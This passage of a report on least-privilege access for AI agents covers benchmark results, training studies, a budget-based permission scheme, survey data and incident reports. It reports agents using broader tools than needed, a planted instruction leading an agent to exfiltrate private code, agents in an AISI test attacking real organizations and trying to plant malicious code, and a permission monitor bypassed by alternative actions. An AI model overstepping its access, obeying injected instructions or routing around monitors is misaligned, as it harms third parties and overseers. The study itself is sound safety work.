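| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 84% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 73% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 42% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% | 37% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. The two worst are small, but size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the much larger Qwen3.5-397B reached 33%. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the table is better evidence that models differ than of how current models behave.

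The faults triggered much of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool too early in 53 scenarios: immediately in only 5, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A person might also use the administrator's account after two failed attempts, but the faults were not evidence of whether the third lower-privilege tool would work. An attacker might be able to push an agent towards a higher-privilege tool just by making the lower-privilege ones fail.

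None of these agents broke a rule, because each had permission to use all six tools. The operator could have prevented every case by withholding the three broad tools. The agent's own restraint therefore matters most when the operator has granted more access than the task requires.

### What prompts and training change

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privilege. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A second model's score on the same test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests seems to be a different skill from carrying out legitimate ones with little authority.

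Instructions help a little. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. The agents made fewer over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened once tools started to fail, when agents most needed the advice.

Training models to choose narrower tools worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt. The score was highest for finishing with narrow tools and lowest for using a broad tool without trying a narrow one. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 65% to 27%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Some of the gain may not carry over to other settings, because the training scenarios followed the same design as the test.

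Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, provide evidence on how well such training carries over. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands and tool calls inside a sandbox. Software gave each action six scores between 0 and 1, for changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. Let $z$ be the highest score a run reached in each of the six areas and $z_{\text{req}}$ the level the task justifies. The excess authority is then

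$$\Delta = \max(z - z_{\text{req}},\, 0)$$

calculated separately for each area. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, editing the code counts as excess, even if the edit is correct. If the task is to copy information from one service into a database, writing to the database doesn't count. The reward rose with success and fell with excess authority, and attempts that the sandbox blocked counted against the model too.

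Tu and Tu then ran the model 2,896 times on 500 tasks it hadn't seen. They call a run a "safe success" if the agent completes the task with sufficient evidence and no excess authority.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Completed, but with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| Not completed | 31.08% | 0.73% |

Most of the 34-point improvement came from the agent learning to finish tasks. Under 4 points came from a decline in excess authority, which was never very common here. But the agent also learned restraint, since the share of completed runs with excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. These figures are for the best of three training runs. In a smaller test, that training run scored 97.63% and the other two about 86%, compared with 61.65% before training.

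The trained model did much worse on ToolPrivBench. After seeing the result, Tu and Tu trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's scenarios but not copied from it. The table shows the over-privileged rate with the benchmark's usual prompt and with one that includes an instruction to use least privilege.

| Version of the model | Usual prompt | Least-privilege prompt |
|---|---|---|
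| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more | 38.1% | 26.7% |

Training on the first 1,500 tasks made no difference with the usual prompt. The model showed almost perfect restraint with familiar tools but none with unfamiliar ones, and asking for restraint in the prompt only partly restored it. Even after training on similar tasks, the model still failed to show restraint more than one time in four at best. Tu and Tu conclude that such training should add to permission checks and sandboxes, not replace them. That seems right, although a larger model trained on more varied tasks might do better.

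### Showing an agent what authority costs

An agent choosing between two tools usually can't see how much authority each one involves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing the agent a price for that authority. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can get temporary additions, up to a limit its owner sets. It pays for these from a budget that refills over time. Software outside the model sets the prices and issues and revokes the credentials.

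The cost per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g\, w_g$$

where $g$ runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor $h_g$ is 1 for a first request and rises if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier $s$ depends on how many of three properties the session has acquired: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change something or send data out. With one property $s$ is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget is left.

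Suppose an agent that reads public bug reports has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. The bug reports are untrusted input, so the session already has one property. Borrowing read access to the code costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Borrowing both read and write access costs $3 \times (1+3) = 12$, because writing to a public repository adds a second property. In the paper's illustration, the agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for six more and then returns both, at a cost of 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240. An agent conserving its budget would therefore choose the plan with less authority.

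In a second illustration, the agent receives a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It borrows access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The rule against combining the three properties stops it from publishing anything. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can reach and for how long, and an agent can read a great deal in a few minutes.

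Under the rule, a single session also couldn't finish the October task, because it would reach all three properties by combining suppliers' invoices, a confidential ledger and the right to save drafts. Starting sub-agents wouldn't help, because they inherit the session's properties. The company would need a trusted step that cleans the matcher's results and passes them to a separate session. The four typed numbers in the matcher's report might serve as the cleaned results.

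Parkinson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with example numbers but report no experiment. An agent might ignore the prices, or save its budget by leaving work undone. Prices could also help an attacker, since a high price suggests that a resource is sensitive. The limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation if every credential it can use comes from the issuing software, but this condition is hard to meet because many tools keep their own credentials.

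### How much authority operators grant

Figures on unused permissions mostly concern people and ordinary software. Rijo (2026), in *Least-privilege access*, reports Microsoft's finding that users and programs use under 5% of the cloud permissions they hold. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which the share was 1%. Companies that sell security software benefit from alarming figures like these. The figures also don't measure over-granting exactly, because an unused permission may be there for emergencies.

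Another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite examined 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test code automatically, and found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. A script does the same job every time, so the permissions it needs are much easier to work out than an agent's. If developers rarely restrict scripts to the permissions they need, they probably won't do better with agents unless a tool does it for them.

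Convenient credentials also lead to over-granting on GitHub. A user can connect an agent with an older type of access token that covers every repository the user can reach. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can change something. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. GitHub offers narrower tokens that would allow this. But the next task may be to fix a build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. The broad token saves the user from creating a new one each time.

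The main figures on agents come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter of respondents chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, the least common answer. Constraints built into the AI itself, outside containment and human oversight were all near the top. Yet most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

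Zorz quotes an explanation from Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for limiting what systems can reach and so has an interest in the problem. Nandakumara says that scopes for new agents are hard to define and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, so companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes." His explanation is plausible despite his company's interest, because Noyan's classifier left about a fifth of tasks without a permission they needed, and an operator who expects that many interruptions has a good reason to grant too much access.

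### Who approves what agents do

In the same survey, 70% said AI now decides and acts alone in cases that required a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten organizations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work. And 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place.

Three in four organizations surveyed reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported an agent accessing data it shouldn't have or starting an unapproved action. These figures are self-reported, and respondents may not know what their agents do. Although 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an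 agent takes. The true number of incidents could therefore be higher than the survey suggests.

When people review an agent's requests, they approve nearly all of them. Tu and Tu report that Anthropic found users of Claude Code accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic makes Claude Code and used the figure as a reason to introduce a more automatic system.

A 93% approval rate can result from either careful or careless reviewing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 60 others that seem unnecessary, approves 93%. An inattentive user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 9 of the 10 harmful requests. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and count the ones users approve. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a study of this kind, which would also compare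 single prompts with grouped ones that explain the request.

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, has models decide which actions to allow. In Anthropic's own test on 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Outside researchers, whose results Tu and Tu also cite, found that it missed up to 81% in a stress test, and that 36.8% of the actions never reached its classifier. An agent can often make the same change in several ways, for example by editing a file instead of running a command, and a check on one doesn't cover the others. Both tests used difficult cases, so neither measures how often auto mode fails in everyday use. But the gap between their results is a good reason to want outside measurements of such products.

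### A test with the internet left open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered in July 2026 that it had given its agents too much access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models worked on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. AISI had left their internet access open, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used this access to act against real people and organizations.

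| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no real-world harm from them. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

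These rates come from one challenge under unusual conditions, so they are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. The case is more useful as an example of how an operator sets scope. The agents needed to download tools, so AISI gave them access to the whole internet. It didn't tell them to keep away from real people, because it saw no need for that instruction with models trained to behave well. AISI says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The same scope can therefore become too wide as agents become more capable.

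The model's own judgment was a poor substitute for a limit. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

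AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring of tests, and could resume most of its work. Open internet access is no longer its standard for cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Blocking unneeded websites wouldn't be enough if agents can both download software from an allowed site and post to it, so the limits may also have to cover what agents do on allowed sites.

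An operator can also grant access without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one. Anthropic found one of the incidents, from January 2026, only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that ordinary use may never reveal this kind of mistake.

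### What official bodies ask for

Official bodies largely agree on least privilege. Scientists, companies and government institutes at an international exchange in Singapore in May 2026 put it first among ten principles for managing agents. They want an agent's scope to fit its current task and change when the task does, and any wider access to require explicit authorization.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce those limits through authentication and authorization. The country's Cyber Security Agency has drafted similar advice that would give each agent in a system its own privileges. In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have suggested different levels of trust for agents depending on how an organization sets them up. In 2026, they also launched an initiative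 on standards for agents.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends giving agents only the permissions a task requires and never letting them run as administrators. A Chinese industry alliance also recommends periodically reviewing the permissions of agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. OpenClaw can run directly on a user's computer with all of that user's permissions, so anyone who hijacks it could control the machine.

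OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends checking an agent's access before each tool call, limiting how often the agent can make calls, and looking for attempts to get around the restrictions.

By July 2026 these bodies were treating least privilege as a baseline for secure agents, but none had made it an enforceable rule. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. Those records would help an investigator find out what an agent did, but a company could keep complete logs and still give the agent far too much access.

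The advice to grant only what is necessary also leaves the hardest work to operators, who must find out what is necessary and decide how many wrongful refusals to accept. One operator could comply by removing a few unused tools from an agent's list, and another by limiting every argument of every call.

Government bodies have issued more guidance since the summer's incidents. Australia's cyber security website now includes *Securing AI testing environments*. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the controls AISI considers most urgent for companies building the most capable models. AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hopes the practices it develops with these companies could later inform formal technical standards.
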